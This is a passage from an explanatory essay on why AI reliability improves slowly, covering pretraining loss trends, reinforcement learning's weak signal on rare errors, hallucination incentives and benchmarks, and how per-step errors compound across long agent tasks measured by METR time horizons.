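They also leave open how far synthetic data, which models write themselves, can extend the supply. Synthetic data suits a long tail because a developer can ask for a thousand examples of something that occurs once in a million pages, but someone first has to think of the case, and then check that the examples are right. Patel and Han relay a more hopeful point from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that AI systems could automate the choice of data by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

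### The sudden fall in loss during 2026

The largest apparent break in a learning curve so far came in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes from its ability to predict text and that other training methods mostly harness it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

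OpenAI tested the 13 models in the series on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fitted two straight lines to the resulting losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of about four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend.

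A fixed power law can't produce this if compute and data grow by the same factor each year. The loss above the floor would fall by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop would shrink. Either OpenAI's compute and data began to grow much faster, its methods improved quickly, or the measurements are misleading.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may have distorted the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the figures may not correct for such a change at GPT-4o, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The blog's author doubts that the break is an artifact, though. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't directly explain a break in 2026, but it could have distorted the slow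 stretch before it.

The more persuasive deflationary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to the same blog, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. If so, the gains from two years of research and unused computing capacity would have arrived within months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

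Three years at Cotra and Denain's slow rate followed by nine months at the fast rate would lower the loss by roughly 0.18, or about 0.05 a year. Nearly two-thirds of the drop would come in the last nine months. If those months included delayed gains, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the long-run pace than the latest slope, which is about three times steeper.

Anthropic's data gives this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The researchers think part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which would leave Anthropic with less catching up to do. But if Anthropic's progress also sped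 up, catching up can't be the full explanation. The two companies used different test data, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

### Falling loss and failed tasks

Even if the break is entirely real, models aren't necessarily gaining nines faster now. Loss and task performance have moved separately for several years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this stage.

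In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect across models with downloadable weights. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's capability index still rose about half as fast over time as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

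In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. In a preliminary note, METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of reasoning before an answer. The indexes let models write as much as they like, while loss measures prediction one token at a time. A model could therefore gain a lot on tasks by reasoning better, even if its predictions improved little, and a model that predicts much better might gain less than expected.

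An index of average ability also doesn't measure residual error. To measure directly how much training compute each additional nine of reliability takes, a developer would have to test a series of models on the same set of tasks and plot failure rate against compute. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a fall of 0.15 in OpenAI's data might come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better predictions about rare functions and unusual bugs. Splitting the test sample by how often similar code appears in the training data would show which.

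## Why training corrects rare errors slowly

Reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, so it can only correct mistakes the model makes while a program or person is scoring it. As the model improves, it makes fewer of these mistakes, and each one takes longer to find.

### When every attempt succeeds

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe one such training run in detail. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers, which a program could check. They began with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which repeats four steps:

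1. The model attempts each problem 16 times.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

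If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.26 and the failure has an advantage of −3.87, so a lone failure has a strong effect when it occurs. But if all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

The table shows how quickly useful groups disappear. The last column uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), in which a model with success rate p needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure.

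| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no failure | Attempts needed for a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 3 |
| 90% | 19% | 10 |
| 99% | 85% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1,000 |

In the DAPO run, the number of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the updates, which became noisier.

A different training algorithm would not remove the difficulty. Some algorithms compare each attempt with an expected score instead of with a group of other attempts, but if a model succeeds at a task 99% of the time, each success is barely better than expected and changes the model very little. At 99.9% reliability, a model fails only once in a thousand attempts, however the algorithm processes the scores.

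### What it costs to find the failures

DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which every attempt got the same score and keeps generating new groups until the batch is full of mixed ones. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five changes the researchers made. The model had to generate more attempts but needed fewer updates, so total training time hardly changed.

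That result provides little evidence about the last few percent of errors. The model solved at most half the competition problems, and dynamic sampling also discards groups in which every attempt fails, so the gain may have come mostly from spending less effort on problems that were too hard.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each mixed group multiplies the odds of success on a task by the same factor. Going from 90% to 99% raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, and going from 99% to 99.9% raises them to 999:1. Each step multiplies the odds by roughly ten, so each nine takes about the same number of mixed groups. But finding a mixed group takes ten times as many attempts at 99.9% as at 99%. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes equal work would therefore hold for the number of updates to the model, but each nine would take about ten times as much computing as the one before. Real training could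 do better, because one correction may fix errors on many tasks at once.

Researchers also disagree about how well dynamic sampling works. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked after about 75 training steps, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that dynamic sampling raises accuracy but finds it inefficient on tasks the model usually fails. On those tasks, it mainly makes the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers, and does less to reinforce the rare right ones.

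More efficient methods use less compute on tasks that offer little to learn. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* makes one attempt per problem and gives low priority to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) makes attempts in stages and stops once one succeeds. If they all fail, it substitutes an earlier correct answer to the same problem, if one is available.

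These are sensible ways to raise an average score, but they direct effort away from the remaining errors on nearly solved tasks. Storing old correct answers, for instance, helps with hard problems but doesn't supply the failures that are scarce when accuracy is near 100%. Training on harder problems may still fix some of the remaining errors if it exposes the same weakness. That isn't guaranteed, since *DAPO* reports that a model's final score on its training problems often correlated little with its accuracy on new ones.

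A developer could instead train for pass^k by rewarding the model only when all 16 attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all 16 succeed with probability p^16, which has a slope of 16 × p^15. A small improvement on a task at 99% would then count about 14 times as much as it does under ordinary scoring, while a small improvement on a task at 50% would count for almost nothing. This would focus training on nearly solved tasks, but the model would still have to make a rare error during training before it could learn from it.

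### New abilities or only more consistent ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given enough attempts. In one experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

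A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose just because the trained models were less varied, but making their outputs more random closed only part of it.

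There are two main replies to Yue and colleagues. *DAPO* reports that training produced new ways of reasoning, such as going back to check earlier steps, which the model had hardly ever done before. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because a habit that is very rare in a few samples may still appear among thousands. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers stronger evidence. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose in models from three families.

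The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues found that a model can solve more problems after distillation, which trains it on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The curriculum method also brings in outside help. This probably means that a model that learns only from its own attempts mainly becomes more consistent, and that new abilities come more easily from new information. Yue and colleagues worked with fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result.

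Turning pass@k into pass@1 mostly helps reliability. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of ten tasks, and training leaves it always succeeding on six and always failing on four. Its pass@1 rises only from 50% to 60%, but its pass^4 rises from 6% to 60%. Its pass@4 falls from 94% to 60%. Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model, described earlier, showed a milder change. Its average rose, and its pass@20 stayed almost the same.

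The drawback is the four failed tasks. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems with a success rate near 100%, but also the number at 0%. Once a task reaches 0%, every attempt in every group fails, so that task also provides no training signal. Training can therefore turn an occasional failure into a permanent one that it has no direct way to repair.

New releases of commercial models also improve in some areas and get worse in others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on one coding test, because it more often left out key facts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, most scores rose, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured declines in the presentation of office work and on one of three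 coding tests. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model that is better overall is better at every task. Because developers change many things between releases, these comparisons can't show that fixing one failure caused another.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors persist because there is no pattern to learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

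"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a lower bound on how often a model makes factual errors after pretraining. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning starts from a statistical rule, the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If the collection grew, about a fifth of the new mentions would concern people it had not covered before. A model that accurately imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about that often. But it has no information about the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so a guess is almost always wrong. The number of facts seen once indicates how many facts the model has never seen, though the facts seen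 once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The number of unseen facts also determines the error of Hutter's memorizing learner.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result that also covers errors with other causes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. They imagine a test in which a model must sort valid statements from random errors, mixed in equal numbers. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The share of errors in the text a model generates is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus two corrections that are usually small. If valid and false birthdays look exactly alike, the model's error rate on the test is 50%, and nearly every birthday it generates is wrong.

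The bound applies only to calibrated models, meaning roughly that the probabilities they assign match how common things are in the text. Models are usually calibrated after pretraining, but later training can change that. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Innovation* (2026) examines the original version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which also assumes, roughly, that no unseen statement is much more probable than the others. Without that assumption, the bound doesn't guarantee any hallucinations once the training text is large enough. The result explains why a newly pretrained model makes up facts, but it doesn't prove that finished products must.

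### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why hallucinations survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who select for high scores will choose the model that guesses.

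Training can also directly reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under DAPO's scoring rule, "I don't know" scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If a model says "I don't know" 15 times out of 16 and guesses correctly once, the correct guess has an advantage of 3.87 and each "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.26, so the algorithm makes guessing more likely.

Penalizing wrong answers would make guessing less rewarding. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, that threshold rises to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, arguing that a few specialized hallucination tests will not outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

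The incentive is clear, but the paper doesn't show how much of the problem that incentive causes. Developers can already penalize wrong answers in their own training, however public tests score them, and some evidently care about hallucination. Declining too often also makes a model less useful.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that does penalize wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the version from October 2026 has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

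incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The last three figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

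The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Hallucination rate | All questions: right | All questions: wrong | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 79% |
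| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 96% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because its exact accuracy was not published. It ranked second to Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between 65% and 79%, and it answered between 12% and 21% of all questions incorrectly.

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 despite its higher hallucination rate, because it knows more. The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so the last column is a better guide to whether to trust an answer. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, which is lower than Carbon's.

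According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis had measured 51% for the same model. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis almost certainly measured different things, so a hallucination rate means little unless readers know which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

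### What the differences reveal about training

The spread from 4% to 59% evidently depends a great deal on how developers train and configure their models, although they have not disclosed enough to show which decisions were responsible. General ability alone can't explain it, because GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Carbon score within a few points of one another on the firm's overall index. Rare facts alone can't explain it either, because Argon gets fewer questions right than any other model in the table but rarely makes up an answer.

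Changes over time support the same conclusion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15% on the older version of the test. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

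Argon's fall from 15% to 4% between versions of the test is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but that should barely have affected the rate, which is calculated only from questions the model doesn't get right. Something else probably changed, such as the grading, the mix of remaining questions or the model itself.

A model that guesses less sometimes gives fewer right answers. On the older test, Argon's accuracy was 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but it answered only about 7.5% of all questions wrong, compared with roughly 22.5% for Gemini. If the two models had the same knowledge, Argon lost one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. OpenAI avoided this tradeoff with GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy rose by four points as its rate fell.

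A higher rate doesn't always mean a worse model. Carbon's rate is almost three times Argon's, but it answered about 10% more of the questions correctly and only 2.5% more incorrectly. Carbon's rate also falls from 11% to 4% when the user chooses medium instead of high reasoning effort.

The improvements came after a prominent index began to penalize guessing, which fits Kalai and colleagues' claim that incentives matter. But the penalty is still small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the hallucination rate 5% of the index and accuracy on the same questions 10%. With those weights and Carbon's current scores, a guess is worthwhile if it has at least a 58% chance of being right. Another 10% of the index comes from a test of reasoning and knowledge that has no such penalty, so any guess is worth making. The gains can also reverse. On the current version of the hallucination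 test, OpenAI's hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, training a model never to guess would be a mistake. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails, but someone who asks for a birthday usually can't check the answer quickly. A developer that wants one model for both jobs has to train it to recognize when a wrong guess would go unnoticed.

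## How small error rates compound over long tasks

An unnoticed wrong guess does the most damage when later work depends on it. Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with probability p. It then succeeds with probability p^n, the same formula as pass^k for repeated attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds at a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

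Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the number of steps the agent can complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 or 0.99 gives the length for a stricter standard.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

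Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability per step adds more than 6,000 steps to the length of task a model can complete half the time. That is ten times the gain from going from 99% to 99.9%, so the last errors are the most valuable to remove for long tasks.

Longer achievable tasks partly offset the extra data or compute needed for each additional nine of per-step reliability. When errors are rare and independent, a model has a 50% chance of completing n steps without an error, where n is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. If the error rate follows a power law with exponent b, n grows as D^b, where D is the data or compute. With b at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute adds one nine and makes achievable tasks ten times as long.

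### Shrinking gains and growing tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic of compounding errors to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. It shows that task length can keep doubling while the gains in step accuracy shrink towards zero. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% in successive years, the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from about 3 to 7, 14 and 27.

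People have also used the same formula to argue for a pessimistic conclusion. Sinha and his coauthors credit similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The algebra is correct in both the optimistic and pessimistic readings, but they differ over whether accuracy per step can keep approaching 100%, which the formula doesn't determine.

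To measure how models behave over many steps, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which a person with a pencil could do almost indefinitely.

Nearly all the models in this experiment got the first step right. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had made an error in more than half of its runs. That corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could do each step.

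In a second experiment, the models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. The researchers searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below is the accuracy per addition that would produce that result if the additions were independent.

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per addition |
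|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These four models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, but over a long list, the best handled 18 times as many numbers as the worst. Reasoning made an even bigger difference. Models that had to answer directly, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, couldn't handle more than about six numbers.

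Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, their results show that a model can fail a long task even when it has all the knowledge and planning the task requires.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-total experiment, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so p^n alone is not enough to predict the results. The researchers considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the presence of the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

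Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely next text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

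Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them focus on solving the task instead of continuing the pattern of errors. They also worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. Telling models to recheck the total each time gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

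The size of this effect in practical work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% to 48% of annotated failures from three agent tests, but they acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong in those tests is subjective.

Self-conditioning also matters less to p^n than it first appears, because the formula already assumes that the first mistake ruins the task. Self-conditioning hurts when the agent could still have recovered, because it makes recovery less likely. A decline caused by the length of the conversation does lower p^n, because it raises the chance of the first mistake.

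### Task length in human time

Most work doesn't divide into equal, countable steps. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR (2026) explains the calculation in a March post on its modeling assumptions. The test has about 230 tasks, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. In simplified form, the curve is

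success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/β), and the 99% horizon would be h / 99^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a user could give each problem to a different copy of the model.

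The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon in one kind of work may have a horizon of a minute or two in another.

### A constant chance of failing

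Why should an agent that can do a day's work fail at two days' work, when it could simply do a day's work twice? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered with a version of p^n that uses minutes in place of steps. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is the same throughout. The success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

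success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is 32% of it, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve did, although he had not yet compared them formally.

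The constant-hazard model fit the results for people less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, that implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that, even if nobody corrects anything, the average success rate of a group of people with different half-lives falls more slowly than any single half-life would predict.

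### A chance of failing that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the scale of task length, and κ determines how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part wearing out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a newborn who survives the dangerous first months.

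Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. The consistency across models persuaded him. A better fit alone would not have, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He put κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table gives the success rates these values imply.

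| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means a model succeeds more often on tasks beyond that horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than it would with a constant hazard. The shorter tasks matter more for reliability, because anyone who needs 99% success has to stay far below the 50% horizon. Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and its κ. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but the way it changed over time had not become more like the human pattern. He warns against reading much into this, since many of the older models failed almost every task and so provided little data to fit.

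It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. METR's data shows how often models complete tasks of different lengths, but not when in a run they fail. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could create the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. The agent succeeds at 58% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same hazard, squaring that rate twice would give its success rate on four-hour tasks, 12%. The actual rate is 36% because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks, and this makes the hazard appear to fall.

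Real tasks probably differ this much, since GPT-5 either always or never solved most of the tasks near its horizon. The cause of the decline doesn't matter for predicting success on a randomly chosen task of a given length, but it does for deciding whether an agent that has worked for an hour without trouble now needs less supervision. If the decline comes from a mixture of easier and harder tasks, the hour of success is evidence that this task is one of the easier ones, but working on it has not made the agent more dependable.

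### One model and three curves

For GPT-5, the choice of curve makes a large difference to the estimated 80% horizon. In August 2025, LessWrong user tdko posted METR's estimates of 137 minutes for the model's 50% horizon and 25 minutes for its 80% horizon. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, which is well above METR's estimate but within the 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes given in the same discussion.

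In the table, the constant-hazard curve passes through the 50% estimate, and the other two pass through both estimates. This requires a β of 0.81 for the logistic curve and a κ of 0.67 for the Weibull curve.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
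| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The 99% figures show how much the estimated horizon depends on the choice of curve and are not measurements of GPT-5. The logistic and Weibull curves give almost identical horizons up to 90% reliability, then differ by a factor of two at 99% and four at 99.9%. Ord reports a much larger gap, with a Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton had fitted each curve to all the task results, so the curves did not have to agree at 80%.

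Better data in the middle of the range might not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. When METR tested several curves on tasks left out of the fit, these two predicted the results about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

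The 80% estimate comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% estimate, so METR warns that better results on hard tasks can lower it. The March post gives an example with Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the model's whole curve. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

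Errors in the estimated task lengths also tend to push the 80% horizon down. METR's rough correction would raise it by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The method may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and the 44 minutes predicted by a constant hazard. One reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

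The estimated 50% horizon can also change when the task set is revised. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214 after adding tasks and correcting others. Estimates for higher success rates also depend heavily on the 80% horizon. With the 50% horizon held at 137 minutes, moving the 80% horizon from one end of its confidence interval to the other changes the Weibull 99% horizon from 0.2 seconds to more than eight minutes. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the 50% and 80% horizons tend to move together, but it helps explain why METR does not publish 99% horizons.

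One of METR's alternative curves for success rate against task length never rises above 99.5%, on the grounds that models, like people, occasionally fail at trivial tasks. If that curve is right, there is no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for a model to succeed at that rate. Making tasks shorter would then be no substitute for removing the remaining errors.

### Mistakes that agents repair

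All these curves describe results without explaining how agents fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The model's most doubtful assumption is that an agent can never correct a mistake.

If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes, a fraction e × (1 − r) of its steps cause the task to fail. Repairing nine in ten mistakes therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many, such as by raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%. With these repairs, an agent with 99% accuracy per step could complete a task of 693 steps half the time, up from 69 steps without them.

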